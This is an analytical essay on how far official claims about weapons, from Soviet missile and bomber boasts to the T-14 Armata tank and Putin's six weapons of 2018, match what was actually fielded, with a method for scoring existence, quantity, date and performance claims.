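# How Well Official Statements About Military Technology Predict Actual Capability

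## What counts as an official claim, and what counts as a fielded weapon

Official statements about military technology are governments' public claims about their own weapons and their rivals'. Examples include a president announcing a new missile, a ministry publishing a ten-year purchasing plan, and a minister warning parliament about what another country will have by the end of the decade. Other governments plan around such statements, and anyone forecasting military power has to decide how far to believe them. That is difficult because the speaker usually knows much more than the audience and often gains something if the audience believes the claim.

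Official claims about weapons are rarely simply true or false. Russia planned to bring the S-500, a long-range air-defence missile system, into service in late 2016. Dyner (2021), in *Assessment of the Russian Armed Forces' State Armament Programme in 2011–2020*, a study for the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), found the system still in testing in June 2021. The weapon existed and engineers were working on it, but it was more than four years late, and the armed forces had none of the 38 planned sets.

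For scoring purposes, an official claim is a public statement by someone who is accountable for the weapon: a head of state or government, a minister, a serving senior officer, or the government itself in a published plan. Directors of state-owned arms factories also count, but a forecaster should track their record separately from the ministry's because they are selling the weapons they describe. An unnamed "source in the defence industry" does not count, because nobody is accountable if the claim fails and nobody can look up the speaker's record.

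### From the drawing board to war

A weapon takes years, sometimes decades, to get from an idea to an army, and at almost every point along the way an official can truthfully announce something. The usual order is this:

1. Research. Engineers study whether the thing can work.
2. Prototype. A factory builds one or a few examples.
3. Testing. The maker, and then the military, try it out.
4. Production. The factory builds it in series, to a settled design.
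5. First unit. One military unit has the weapon and enough training to use it. Western armed forces call this point initial operational capability.
6. Full deployment. Every unit in the plan has it.
7. Performance in war. An enemy is now trying to make it fail.

A weapon is *fielded* when it reaches a military unit that can use it, which means the first-unit stage or later. Designs, successful tests and parade appearances do not count. Programmes do not always follow the stages in order (armies have sent prototypes to war), but they do so often enough for the order to be useful.

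Officials often describe a weapon's current stage in words that suggest a later one. In August 2017 Yury Borisov, then Russia's deputy defence minister, spoke about the T-14 Armata, a new tank with an unmanned turret and an armoured capsule for the crew. According to TASS (2017), the Russian state news agency, Borisov said the ministry had a contract for 100 of them, for delivery before 2020. Interfax headlined its report *Russian Armed Forces to receive 100 Armata tanks by 2020* (2017). In the same report, Borisov explained that the tank was in trial use, that serial production would come afterwards, and that the ministry would not hurry into large purchases. These statements may all have been accurate at the time, but someone who read only the headline would have pictured 100 tanks in regiments, when Russia had a contract and some trial vehicles.

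Some official labels fall between testing and production. In 2021 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, called the batch of T-14 tanks planned for 2022 "experimental-industrial". British defence intelligence concluded in January 2023 that any T-14s with the troops were unlikely to have met the usual standards for operational equipment, according to a summary by Army Recognition. Classifying the 2022 batch as production would therefore probably have overstated its readiness.

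### Four kinds of claim, and how to score them

Besides having different stages, a single sentence can contain several claims, which may turn out quite differently. For example, an official might say, "We have tested a new cruise missile that no existing defence can stop, and by 2030 the army will have sixty of them."

The statement that the missile exists and has flown is an existence claim. The statement that no defence can stop it is a performance claim, which is about what the weapon can do. "Sixty" is a quantity claim, and "by 2030" is a date claim. The speaker could easily be right about the test and wrong about everything else. Marking the whole sentence "true" because the missile is real is a worse mistake than marking it all "false", which loses the useful fact that this speaker does not invent tests.

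We rate each claim that a weapon exists as true or false for a specific stage of its development or use. In 2015, "Russia has a new tank" was true of a prototype but not of a tank in service.

The score for a quantity claim is the percentage of the promised number delivered by the promised date. If an official promises 60 missiles by the end of 2030 and the army has 15 by then, the score is 25%. Only deliveries at the stage the official named should count, so trial vehicles do not count toward a promise of serially produced ones.

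Date claims are measured by slippage, the time between the date promised and the date achieved. If the sixtieth missile arrives in 2036, the slippage is six years. The 25% and the six years describe the same failure, so a tally should count them once. If a weapon has still not arrived, its slippage is recorded as a minimum. For the S-500 in June 2021, that was at least four and a half years. Averages should include these cases even though they have no final number, because weapons that never arrive are the worst failures and leaving them out makes the speaker look more punctual than the record warrants.

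The performance score is the measured result divided by the claimed result, so a missile with a claimed range of 2,000 km that flies 1,500 km scores 75%. Where a smaller number is better, as with accuracy, the score is the claimed result divided by the measured one, so a missile that lands 40 metres from its target after a claim of 10 metres scores 25%. The claim "No existing defence can stop it" implies a success rate of 100%, so if defenders shoot down three out of ten, the score is 70%. Very often nobody outside the programme has measured the result. The score should then be left blank, because a zero would mean that someone had tested the weapon and it had failed completely.

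Many official claims are too vague to score as they stand. The best remedy is to write down the loosest and strictest reasonable readings of a claim before looking at the outcome, then score both. Some claims can't be proved wrong even on the strictest reading. Bisaccio (2024), in *Chemezov Casts Doubt on T-14 Armata Deployment in Ukraine*, reports that in 2021 a Russian official promised "more than 40" serial T-14s after 2023. Because "after 2023" sets no deadline, the promise can't be proved wrong, however few tanks have been delivered. Such claims should be left out of the success rate, but the report should note how often a speaker makes them.

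A claim that is not yet due stays open, neither kept nor broken, however unlikely it looks. When an official replaces "by 2020" with "by 2025", the new statement is a separate claim, and the old one still falls due in 2020. Otherwise, an official could avoid ever missing a deadline by repeatedly postponing it. Without this scoring, there is no data from which to estimate a likelihood ratio (how much more probable a statement is if the capability is real than if it is not).

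### Seventy per cent "modern"

Russia's State Armament Programme for 2011–2020 is a good case study because officials say they kept its main promise, but its most famous tank is still not in regular service. President Dmitry Medvedev approved the programme on 31 December 2010, with a budget of roughly 20 trillion roubles, or about $700 billion at the time. Its main aim was to raise the share of "modern" equipment in the armed forces to at least 70% by the end of 2020. Connolly and Boulègue (2018), in *Russia's New State Armament Programme*, put the starting share at 15%. Dyner, using official figures for 2009, puts it nearer 10%.

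In 2020 both the president and the defence minister reported that the share had passed 70%, and Dyner accepts that Russia met the formal goal. Under the rules above, that counts as a delivered share of 100% with no slippage, which very few large arms programmes could match.

The Russian ministry counts a weapon as "modern" if it is newly built or if a factory has upgraded an old one, and Dyner finds it hard to establish how much of the total is new, how much is upgraded, and how thorough the upgrades were. Connolly and Boulègue point out that retiring old equipment also raises the modern share. Suppose an army has 1,000 tanks, of which 300, or 30%, are modern. If it scraps 400 of the old ones, 300 of the remaining 600 are modern, or 50%. If it then upgrades 120 of the remaining old tanks, the share rises to 420 out of 600, or 70%, even though the army has 400 fewer tanks than it started with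 and has added no new ones.

It would be wrong to conclude that the rearmament was a fiction. Connolly and Boulègue consider it beyond doubt that the deliveries transformed the Russian forces, and Dyner likewise finds that their overall potential grew significantly. But the 70% figure was a promise that the ministry could keep in several ways, some much cheaper than others, and the ministry also did the counting. Promises about particular weapons left less room, and there the results are much more uneven. Dyner's figures for planned and actual deliveries give these scores:

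| Weapon | Planned for 2011–2020 | Received | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-M missile brigades | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Borei-class ballistic missile submarines | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Yars ICBMs (land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km) | 270–280 | 109 | about 40% |
| Yasen-class nuclear submarines | 8 | 1 | about 13% |
| S-500 air-defence sets | 38 | 0 | 0% |

Dyner nevertheless describes the programme as almost entirely implemented, which fits the 70% target but is hard to reconcile with most of these rows. The delivery figures come largely from Russian newspapers and Shoigu, so any errors probably favour the ministry.

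Connolly and Boulègue found that Russian factories delivered fairly large numbers of weapons based on established, mostly Soviet-era designs, including Su-30, Su-34 and Su-35 aircraft and hundreds of modernised T-72B3 and T-90 tanks. They did much worse with new designs. The air force received a single Su-57, a new fighter, in 2020, and the heavy Sarmat missile was still under development when the programme ended. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who oversaw the defence industry, later admitted that the planners had not appreciated how hard it would be to develop new systems after the long gap in orders. This suggests that forecasters assessing an official promise could ask whether the factory has built something similar before.

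### The 2,300 tanks

The T-14 is the best-known failure of the programme, and it shows the need to check who promised what. Accounts of it usually begin with the 2,300 tanks the programme was to buy, a figure given by Dyner and by Connolly and Boulègue (a table in Dyner's study has "300", which looks like a misprint). Vladimir Putin used the figure in a newspaper article in February 2012, which DW's *Putin invests big in military* (2012) reported was a campaign article, published two weeks before a presidential election. The list in Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Declares His Defense Agenda for the Next Decade* has "over 2,300 modern tanks", a phrase that does not mention the Armata.

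Sources disagree about what the number covered. Connolly and Boulègue write of hopes for more than 2,000 T-14s, and Dyner says that Russia at first meant to put the T-14 into service by 2017 and deliver about 2,000 by 2020. Military Periscope's *Eventual Armata Vehicle Production Could Reach 2,300* (2015) applied the figure to Armata vehicles in general, a family that includes a heavy infantry fighting vehicle and an armoured ambulance. Oxford Analytica (2015) took the 2,300 to be new tanks of every type and observed that only "some reports" had tied them to the Armata. Oleg Sienko, then head of Uralvagonzavod, the state-owned factory that makes the tank, plainly did tie them to it. TASS reported him as saying in 2015 that the ministry would receive 2,300 Armatas before 2020.

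The most defensible reading is that Putin promised 2,300 modern tanks and Sienko promised 2,300 Armatas. Counting Sienko's promise against Putin would distort the president's record. Sienko's promise was also open to doubt at the time. Oxford Analytica used the factory's own output forecast, which peaked at 120 tanks a year, to estimate that it could build at most about 330 by 2020. Even at 120 a year, building 2,300 tanks would take about nineteen years.

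Later promises gave smaller numbers or different dates. Shephard Media's *Russia's Armata is coming…* gave 2025 as the delivery date for the 2,300 tanks. Army Recognition's *Russia to receive first 70 T-14 Armata main battle tanks by 2020* (2016) cited an unnamed industry source who expected about 70 by the end of 2019. Borisov then gave a figure of 100. The War Zone's *Russia Can't Afford Its New T-14 Armata Tanks* reported that by July 2018 Borisov, by then deputy prime minister, was asking reporters why Russia should "flood" its forces with Armatas when it had the T-72. In August 2021, another deputy defence minister expected the military to get 20 by the end of that year, according to Janes (2021).

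Bisaccio counts around two dozen pre-production T-14s, which Russia built for trials. Forces News' *Russia 'likely considering' deploying small number of T-14 Armata battle tanks* reports a British Ministry of Defence estimate from January 2023 that production was "probably only in the low tens". Britain was arming Ukraine and had little reason to present the tank favourably, but its estimate agrees with Bisaccio's count. In March 2024 Sergei Chemezov, who runs Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, said that the army had begun to receive serial T-14s but declined to say how many. No source reports any serial deliveries before the end of 2020.

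Sienko's promise scores zero if only fielded tanks count and about 1% if trial vehicles count too. Borisov's scores zero and perhaps a quarter on the same two measures. If "modern" had the ministry's usual meaning, upgraded tanks count towards Putin's 2,300, and there were many of them. Oxford Analytica reported 564 modernised T-72B3s by the spring of 2015, with about 300 more arriving each year. That pace would have brought the total close to 2,300 by the end of 2020, but it did not last (Dyner lists only 100 modernised T-72s for 2020), so the real score was presumably lower. Putin's target was still a respectable partial success if it meant "modern" tanks, but a near-total failure if it meant Armatas.

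The difference in price explains much of this. Dyner puts the price of a T-14 at 250 million roubles, even if mass-produced, and that of an upgraded T-72B3 at 52 million. The ministry could have nearly five modernised T-72s for the price of one T-14, and each raised the "modern" share by as much as a T-14 would have. The ministry reported that the modern share of its armoured vehicles rose from 20% in 2013 to 56% in 2017, when the T-14 had not got past trials. More recently, the T-90M, an improved version of an older tank, has spread more widely. Janes found it in only two Russian units before February 2022 and in about 20 by September 2025.

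The T-14's delay is still growing. In October 2026 Alexander Potapov, the current head of Uralvagonzavod, said that the tank was undergoing staged trials with the troops and that engineers were refining it in light of the war in Ukraine, while the main wartime work had gone to the T-72, T-80, T-90 and even the T-62. The state news agency РИА Новости reported his remarks in *Танк "Армата" дорабатывается с учетом опыта СВО, рассказал глава УВЗ* (2026). Есина (2026), in *Танк Т-14 "Армата" сравнили с Ferrari*, an article in the Russian government's newspaper, still calls it a "prospective" tank. Counting from the end of 2017, the delay is at least eight and a half years. Someone who takes Chemezov at his word might end the count in early 2024, at about six years, but Chemezov named no unit able to use the tanks, and Potapov's account two and a half years later does not sound like a description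 of a fielded weapon.

The T-14's performance claims have no score because no independent test of them is on record. In 2015 the same government newspaper wrote that the armour around the crew could withstand a direct hit from any existing round, and Chemezov called the tank much superior to its predecessors. In August 2023 TASS quoted an industry source as saying that the T-14 had seen action several times in Ukraine, though Bisaccio judges that the deployment was limited and mostly away from the main fighting. Chemezov said the tank was kept out of the war because of its price. According to Ukrainian News' *British intelligence explains why russia does not use Armata tank in war*, British intelligence thought it very likely that Moscow also feared the embarrassment of losing one.

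## Soviet claims about missiles, bombers and missile defence

Soviet leaders made many claims about their weapons, and historians now know how most of them turned out. Under Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country from the mid-1950s until his colleagues removed him in October 1964, politicians and marshals often boasted publicly about nuclear weapons. Most of these claims were in the present tense ("we have", "we have solved"), so their slippage is measured from the day of the speech.

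One of the earliest claims was nearly true when it was made. On 8 August 1953 Georgy Malenkov, then prime minister, told the Soviet parliament that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had a device ready but did not explode it until four days later, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. That bomb drew only part of its energy from fusion, and the first Soviet bomb of the modern two-stage type followed in November 1955. Malenkov's claim was therefore early by four days if the first device counts as a hydrogen bomb, or by two years and three months if only a two-stage bomb does.

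### Twenty-nine bombers

In July 1955, twenty-nine heavy bombers flew in three groups over the Western guests at Moscow's Aviation Day. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) cites later estimates that the Soviet Union had only ten operational bombers at the time. Either some aircraft flew past more than once or most were not ready for service. If the display was a claim about the number of operational bombers, the estimated actual number was 34% of the number claimed.

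The flypast was an unusual sort of claim, though, because no official gave a number. Mihalka notes that Soviet leaders did not cite bombers as the basis of their strategic power before or after it, and preferred to talk about missiles they had not yet tested. Even so, analysts later blamed the flypast for the American "bomber gap" scare, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

A year later, in 1956, the Soviets gave the opposite impression when General Nathan Twining of the US Air Force visited. They showed his party seven heavy bombers and an out-of-date engine factory. When asked why there were so few bombers, Marshal Georgy Zhukov replied that they were in production, "but we are a peaceful people".

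### Rockets "like sausages"

On 21 August 1957 an R-7 missile, which NATO called the SS-6, flew about 6,000 km from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, after failures in May and July. Five days later Moscow announced that it had tested an ICBM that could reach "any part of the world", a phrase quoted in HISTORY.com's *Russia tests an intercontinental ballistic missile* (2009). The test was real, and no other country had flown such a missile. But Moscow did not mention that the dummy warhead had broken up in the upper atmosphere, as another did in September.

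The claim that the missile could reach "any part of the world" was much less accurate. The farthest point on Earth from any launch pad is about 20,000 km away. The R-7 could reach 8,000 to 8,800 km, or 40–44% of that distance, and the improved R-7A could reach about 12,000 km, or 60%. If "any part of the world" meant only the United States, the R-7A had enough range.

Khrushchev soon claimed more than Soviet missile tests had shown. After the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, he said that the country had all the rockets it needed, including long-range ones. In a November interview that TIME excerpted, he told an American reporter that Soviet missiles could not be stopped and that the first one ever launched had "hit the bull's-eye". If he meant the R-7, this was false, because the first one caught fire and came down about 400 km from the pad. His claim that the missiles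 could not be stopped was reasonable, since no country had a working defence against them.

In December 1958, Senate sources reported that Khrushchev had told Senator Hubert Humphrey of an ICBM with a range of 8,694 miles (about 14,000 km), according to the Associated Press' *Russia Claims ICBM Range Exceeds Atlas* (1958). This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than a speech. If Khrushchev did say it, the score is about 60% for the missile the Soviet Union had then and 86% for the R-7A, which did not fly until a year later.

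On 14 November 1958 Khrushchev told the party's Central Committee that production of ICBMs had been "set up successfully", according to the CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM capability* (1959). The same document reports that a Soviet delegate to talks in Geneva told Americans over dinner that the missiles were in mass production. At the party congress that opened in January 1959, Khrushchev again said that production had started, adding that he was not saying so "just to hear ourselves talk", according to The Press' *Production Of Rockets* (1959).

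The November claim was at worst about three months early, since a series-built R-7 flew on 17 February 1959. But Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, went further at the same congress. He thanked those who had equipped the armed forces with intercontinental missiles, although the first combat-ready launch pad did not open until December.

Claims about numbers were much less accurate. In mid-1959 Khrushchev said there were "enough rockets for America, too". In November he said the country had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe all its probable opponents from the face of the earth, and he said much the same in January 1960. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Noon* (2012) also quotes his boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages".

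The opening dates of the launch pads are a good check on these claims. RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the R-7 launch facilies in Plesetsk* lists four pads at Plesetsk, the first Soviet ICBM base, north of Moscow. One became operational on 15 December 1959, another in February 1960 and the last two in July 1961. So when Khrushchev spoke in November 1959 of a stockpile big enough to destroy every likely enemy, no ICBM was on duty at the base, and in January 1960 it had one working pad.

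At the end of 1961 the R-7 force still had four launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* and a 1963 American intelligence estimate published by the State Department both give this figure. Some counts reach five or six by adding pads at the test range in Kazakhstan, which the army might have used in a war. Khrushchev said "enough" without giving a number, so the accuracy of his claim can't be expressed as a percentage, but even six launchers were too few for what he described.

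### Why there were so few

The R-7 was a poor weapon, mainly because of its fuel. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so a crew could not leave a missile fuelled and waiting. Fuelling one took eight to ten hours at best, while an American missile would have arrived in about half an hour. If the order to launch did not come, the crew had to empty the missile within about ten hours.

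An R-7 weighed about 280 tonnes and hung in a steel frame over a pit that carried away the flames. The defence ministry first proposed about fifty pads, then gave up most of them because of the cost. RussianSpaceWeb names three further bases, Neva, Dnepr and Don, that the military planned but never built. Malinovsky said publicly that rocket sites were far easier to hide than airfields, but any reconnaissance aircraft could pick out the R-7's pads.

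Khrushchev's government knew most of this before he began to boast about production. On 28 August 1958, eleven weeks before his November speech, it approved a replacement, the R-16, whose propellants could stay in the tanks. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* calls the R-16 the first practical Soviet ICBM and puts the number in service by early 1966 at about 200. Soviet factories were making ICBMs in 1958, but it was wrong to infer that the army would soon have a great many of them, and Khrushchev was in a position to know that.

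The four launchers were real, and during the Cuban missile crisis a crew placed an R-7A with a nuclear warhead on one of the Plesetsk pads. But the R-7 family was used mainly for spaceflight. RussianSpaceWeb counts a thousand R-7 launches from Plesetsk by December 2024, of which 997 were space launches and three were missile launches. The space flights made the boasts easier to believe, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could clearly carry a bomb a long way, but they did not show how many missiles were ready to launch.

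### A giant bomb, a fly and a rocket round the world

At a party congress in October 1961, Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had a 100-megaton bomb and would test a 50-megaton one at the end of the month. The test took place on schedule, on 30 October, and produced the largest man-made explosion in history. The 100-megaton claim scores 50% on measured yield, which is a little unfair because the designers deliberately halved the power of the test. Nobody has tested the full-power version. The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes, only a specially modified aircraft could carry it, and the armed forces never fielded it.

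At the same congress Malinovsky announced that scientists had "successfully solved" the problem of destroying missiles in flight. A year earlier a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, had written that there was no practical way of stopping a nuclear rocket attack. The change followed a test in March 1961, when an experimental interceptor destroyed the warhead of a test missile over Kazakhstan. Malinovsky was right only if he meant that interception was possible, because the country still had no missile defence.

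Khrushchev said in July 1962 that the Soviet interceptor could "hit a fly in outer space". That December, soon after the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the rocket forces, claimed superiority over the United States in missile defence. In November 1963 the army paraded a missile that Biryuzov said could destroy enemy rockets in the air. Western analysts thought it was a large anti-aircraft missile. According to Mihalka, the missile belonged to a system around Leningrad that never became operational and that the army had begun to dismantle by 1964. Work on a proper missile defence around Moscow had begun in 1962.

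Soviet officers contradicted one another in public. In February 1967 General Kurochkin, the head of a leading military academy, promised that enemy missiles "will not arrive in Moscow". Within days Marshal Andrei Grechko, the first deputy defence minister, conceded that some would get through, and Marshal Vasily Chuikov, who ran civil defence, told television viewers that nothing yet existed that could guarantee the safety of Soviet cities. Chuikov had an interest in saying so, because a perfect missile defence would have left civil defence with little to do. Even so, if solving the problem meant being able to guarantee the safety of cities, his admission indicates that it remained unsolved for at least five years and four months after Malinovsky's speech.

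The "global rocket" was meant to get round an American missile defence. An ordinary ICBM from Russia would come over the Arctic, which American radars covered. The global rocket would put its warhead briefly into orbit, so that it could approach from any direction, and then slow it so that it fell on the target. Khrushchev described such rockets in March 1962 and said in July, "we actually have a global rocket".

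The first tests of the orbital weapon that Mihalka records took place in 1966, about four years after the claim. In May 1965, the army had paraded a 110-foot missile through Red Square while Moscow radio spoke of "gigantic orbital missiles" with no limit to their range. Some Western engineers doubted that the missile's frame would survive the bending forces of a launch. That design never entered service, and a different missile, the SS-9, became the real orbital weapon. Mihalka concludes that the Soviets pursued the weapon in earnest, tested it until 1970 and presumably made it operational. He therefore hesitates to call the claim a true deception, except in its timing. That seems right, because the statement was false in 1962, but a forecaster who had dismissed the weapon as an invention would have been wrong by the end of the decade.

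Claims about mobile missiles were less accurate. In November 1965 General Vladimir Tolubko, the deputy commander of the rocket forces, spoke of "mobile roving intercontinental rocket complexes" that no satellite could find. In April 1969 Marshal Matvei Zakharov said that industry had built a great number of mobile launchers. That year the rocket forces put the missile in question, the SS-13, into fixed silos. They deployed only sixty, none of them on mobile launchers.

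### No need for missiles in Cuba

On 11 September 1962 TASS published a government statement that Soviet rockets were so powerful that there was "no need to search for sites for them" outside the country, giving Cuba as an example. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the first SS-4 missiles had landed at Mariel, Cuba, three days earlier, aboard the freighter *Omsk*. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the first delivery to 15 September, on another ship. Whichever date is right, Khrushchev had approved the plan in July and the shipments were under way when the statement was published.

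The TASS statement was meant to be read as a denial that there were missiles in Cuba, although its literal wording was only about need. Khrushchev was more explicit in private, sending President Kennedy a message that no missile able to reach the United States would go to Cuba. The Soviet ambassador passed on similar assurances without having been told about the missiles, but the foreign minister knew about them when he gave Kennedy the same assurance in person on 18 October. Meanwhile, Radio Moscow listed the cargoes as machine tools, wheat, farm machinery and fertiliser.

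The reason given in the denial was also false. Moscow claimed that its long-range rockets were so powerful that it did not need foreign bases, but Khrushchev wanted the bases largely because the Soviet Union had so few of those rockets. It had plenty of shorter-range SS-4 and SS-5 missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba and so substitute for the ICBMs it lacked.

For forecasting, the denial of September 1962 is best counted separately from the boasts. When Soviet leaders boasted, they usually exaggerated how much they had of something real. A forecaster who had learned from this to look for some truth in every statement would have been badly misled by the denial, which contained none.

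### Weak and loud, strong and modest?

Mihalka, who had earlier studied German deception in the 1930s for the RAND Corporation, thought that all these statements followed a single policy of disguising Soviet strength: "when weak, feigning strength; when strong, feigning parity." Khrushchev's boasts had frightened the Americans into a huge build-up, and in Mihalka's view Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, learned from this to catch up quietly.

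The first half of the theory fits the missile claims of 1957 to 1961 well. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), which Mihalka relies on for most of those claims, had also described an attempt to deceive the West. The theory does not fit three other cases. In 1956 the Soviets were weak in bombers and deliberately tried to appear weak. In 1960 Talensky was frank about missile defence. In January 1962, when the United States was far ahead in ICBMs, Malinovsky feigned parity by saying he was ready to agree that the two sides were equal.

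The second half of Mihalka's argument implies that Soviet boasting should have died down as the force grew from four R-7 launchers in 1961 to more than 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970, but it continued for most of the decade. In July 1965 Brezhnev complained that Western figures for Soviet missile strength did their compilers no credit, and the claims about global and mobile rockets went on until 1969. Mihalka also cites data on silo construction suggesting that the Soviets did not try to hide the scale of the build-up. He can reply that they were still behind for much of this time, so they continued to boast as the weaker side would.

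The tone of Soviet statements changed around 1970. Marshal Nikolai Krylov, the commander of the rocket forces, gave an address or interview every November for Rocket and Artillery Day. In 1968 he spoke of inflicting a "resolute defeat" on aggressors. By 1971 he was calling his missiles a reliable means of deterring them. Strategic missiles last appeared in a Moscow parade in 1974, and in January 1977 Brezhnev said outright that superiority was not his aim. Mihalka would predict this timing.

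The Soviet Union could have feigned parity only if it was ahead. It had more ICBM launchers than the United States, which had stopped at 1,054. But the Americans were fitting several warheads to each missile, which Mihalka describes as a much cheaper way for them to stay ahead. Because the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States in warheads, "parity" was a fair description.

An American analysis that Mihalka quotes at length instead interpreted the new language as a sincere change of mind about nuclear war, which Brezhnev pushed through against resistance. In 1973 and 1974 a civilian expert, Alexander Bovin, and a rear admiral argued in Soviet newspapers over whether anyone could win such a war, and Brezhnev then sided with Bovin. An open quarrel would be odd in a coordinated deception. Mihalka answers that the admiral had not yet received his instructions. That is possible, but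 he admits that very little evidence ties Soviet statements to any deception programme. His best witness is a former Czechoslovak disinformation officer, who described dummy missile ramps built in the 1960s to fool NATO about the Czechoslovak army.

Two further objections affect both the scores and the theory. Les Aspin, an American congressman, and William T. Lee, an analyst, raised one of them in the journal *Strategic Review* in 1980. According to Mihalka, they argued that Soviet leaders were boasting about "strategic" missiles in general, including the medium-range ones aimed at Europe and its neighbours. The Soviet Union was fielding large numbers of these medium-range missiles.

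This objection is partly right. A CIA study of Soviet propaganda (1959) found that Moscow distinguished "long-range" rockets from the "super-long-range" ICBM, so when Khrushchev said in 1957 that he had long-range rockets, he may not have meant ICBMs. The CIA (1960) also noticed that he was careful, even that year, to describe the threat to America as coming from more than one kind of weapon. Read this way, the boast of November 1959 about "probable opponents" was partly true, because most of them were within reach of shorter-range missiles. Mihalka rejects the objection because it cannot account for "enough rockets for America, too" or for Malinovsky's thanks for missiles that he expressly called intercontinental, and he is right about those claims.

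The other objection is that Mihalka had to compare Soviet statements with the American government's public statements about Soviet forces. He concedes that Soviet attempts to fool American intelligence, and the ways officials used this evidence at home, partly discredited it. This no longer matters much for the R-7, since later histories of the Plesetsk base support the count of four. His verdicts on missile defence are less reliable. He suspected that the Leningrad system existed mainly to deceive, and he did not mention the successful interception of March 1961.

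The table scores the main claims.

| Claim | Kind | Outcome | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1953: the US has no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb | Existence | True of an untested device | 4 days; 2 years 3 months to a two-stage bomb |
| July 1955: 29 heavy bombers in a flypast | Quantity (implied) | About 10 operational, or 34% | Not known |
| August 1957: an ICBM has flown | Existence | True | None |
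| August 1957: it can reach any part of the world | Performance | 40–44% for the R-7, 60% for the R-7A | Never achieved by the R-7 |
| November 1958: ICBM production is set up | Existence | True, or nearly | 3 months at most |
| Early 1959: the armed forces have ICBMs | Existence | False when made | About 10 months |
| November 1959: enough rockets to wipe out all probable opponents | Quantity | No ICBM on duty at Plesetsk; partly true if medium-range missiles count | Nearly 4 years, if the 105–120 launchers of October 1963 were "enough" |
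| October 1961: a 50-megaton test by the end of the month | Date | Kept | None |
| October 1961: a 100-megaton bomb exists | Performance | 50% in a test at deliberately reduced power; never fielded | Full power never tested |
| October 1961: missile defence is solved | Performance | True of one test, false of any city | At least 5 years 4 months |
| March–July 1962: a global rocket exists | Existence | False when made; tested later | About 4 years to the first recorded test |
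| September 1962: no need for missiles in Cuba | Existence (denial) | False | Does not apply |
| November 1965: mobile ICBMs are in service | Existence | False; the SS-13 went into silos | At least 4 years |

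## The six weapons Putin announced in 2018

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin devoted the last part of the annual address to the Russian parliament to six new weapons, with a video of each. Putin presented them as the answer to American missile defences, which had been free to grow since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. An annotated English text, RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, has these claims:

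- Sarmat is a heavy ICBM to replace the Soviet-built Voevoda. Putin said that it was in "the active phase of testing", had "practically no range restrictions", could attack over either pole and could get past even the most advanced missile defences.
- Burevestnik, which did not yet have a name, is a cruise missile driven by a small nuclear reactor. Putin said that a test missile had flown successfully in late 2017, that its range was almost unlimited and that Russia could now begin developing the weapon itself.
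- Poseidon, also unnamed then, is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. It would cross oceans at great depth, several times faster than any submarine. Its reactor had finished its tests in December 2017, so here too development could begin.
- Kinzhal is a missile that a fast aircraft carries to its launch point. Putin said that it had completed its tests and had been on trial service in southern Russia since 1 December 2017. It flew at ten times the speed of sound, reached over 2,000 km and could overcome all existing air defences.
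- Avangard is a glide vehicle, which an ICBM lifts to a great height and which then steers towards its target. Putin said it had passed its tests, flew at more than twenty times the speed of sound and was "absolutely invulnerable" to any defence.
- Peresvet, the third weapon without a name, is a laser. Putin said that troops had had it since 2017 and did not say what it could do.

The Soviet boasts that failed worst were about numbers. Putin gave no number for any of the six weapons and no date by which any would be ready, so his speech made claims only about whether they existed and how well they performed. The claims about existence were more modest than the videos suggested. He described only two of the weapons, Kinzhal and the laser, as already with troops, and said of the two nuclear-powered ones only that work on them could start. The claims about performance had almost no qualifications.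 *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, a review Cooper wrote later that year, discusses the six roughly in order of how likely they were to enter service, which is more useful than Putin's order.

### Kinzhal, Avangard and Peresvet

Kinzhal exists, as Putin claimed, and Russian forces have used it in Ukraine. It is the only one of the six weapons with a public record in war. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Federation of American Scientists' yearly survey, describes it as an air-launched ballistic missile that resembles the ground-launched Iskander. Its usual carrier is the MiG-31K, a modified interceptor. In December 2021 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, announced that the air force had formed a regiment of these aircraft that year, and in February 2023 Putin promised to speed up mass production of the missile.

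According to Kristensen and colleagues, the claimed range of 2,000 km adds the distance the aircraft flies to the distance the missile flies. The figure may be fair for the two combined, but the missile's own range must be much shorter.

Putin's claim that Kinzhal could overcome all existing defences has proved false. In May 2023 Ukraine's air force reported that a Patriot, an American air-defence system first fielded in the 1980s, had shot one down over Kyiv, and the Pentagon confirmed it within days. A single interception disproves a claim about "all" defences, but it shows only that Kinzhal's success rate is below 100%. A more precise figure would require a count of the missiles Russia fired at places defended by a Patriot, and both governments have reasons to skew that count. Kinzhal can still be very hard to stop, because most of Ukraine has no Patriot battery nearby.

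Russia has deployed Avangard in small numbers on the SS-19, a Soviet ICBM that entered service in 1980 and had been retired from its original role. Kristensen and colleagues write that the first regiment, at Dombarovsky in the Orenburg region, received its last missiles in December 2021. The second reportedly received its last in December 2023, but satellite images from March 2026 showed crews still laying cables there, so it may not be fully operational. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, counts 12 of the missiles in service, which is under 4% of the roughly 324 ICBMs that Kristensen and colleagues estimate Russia has.

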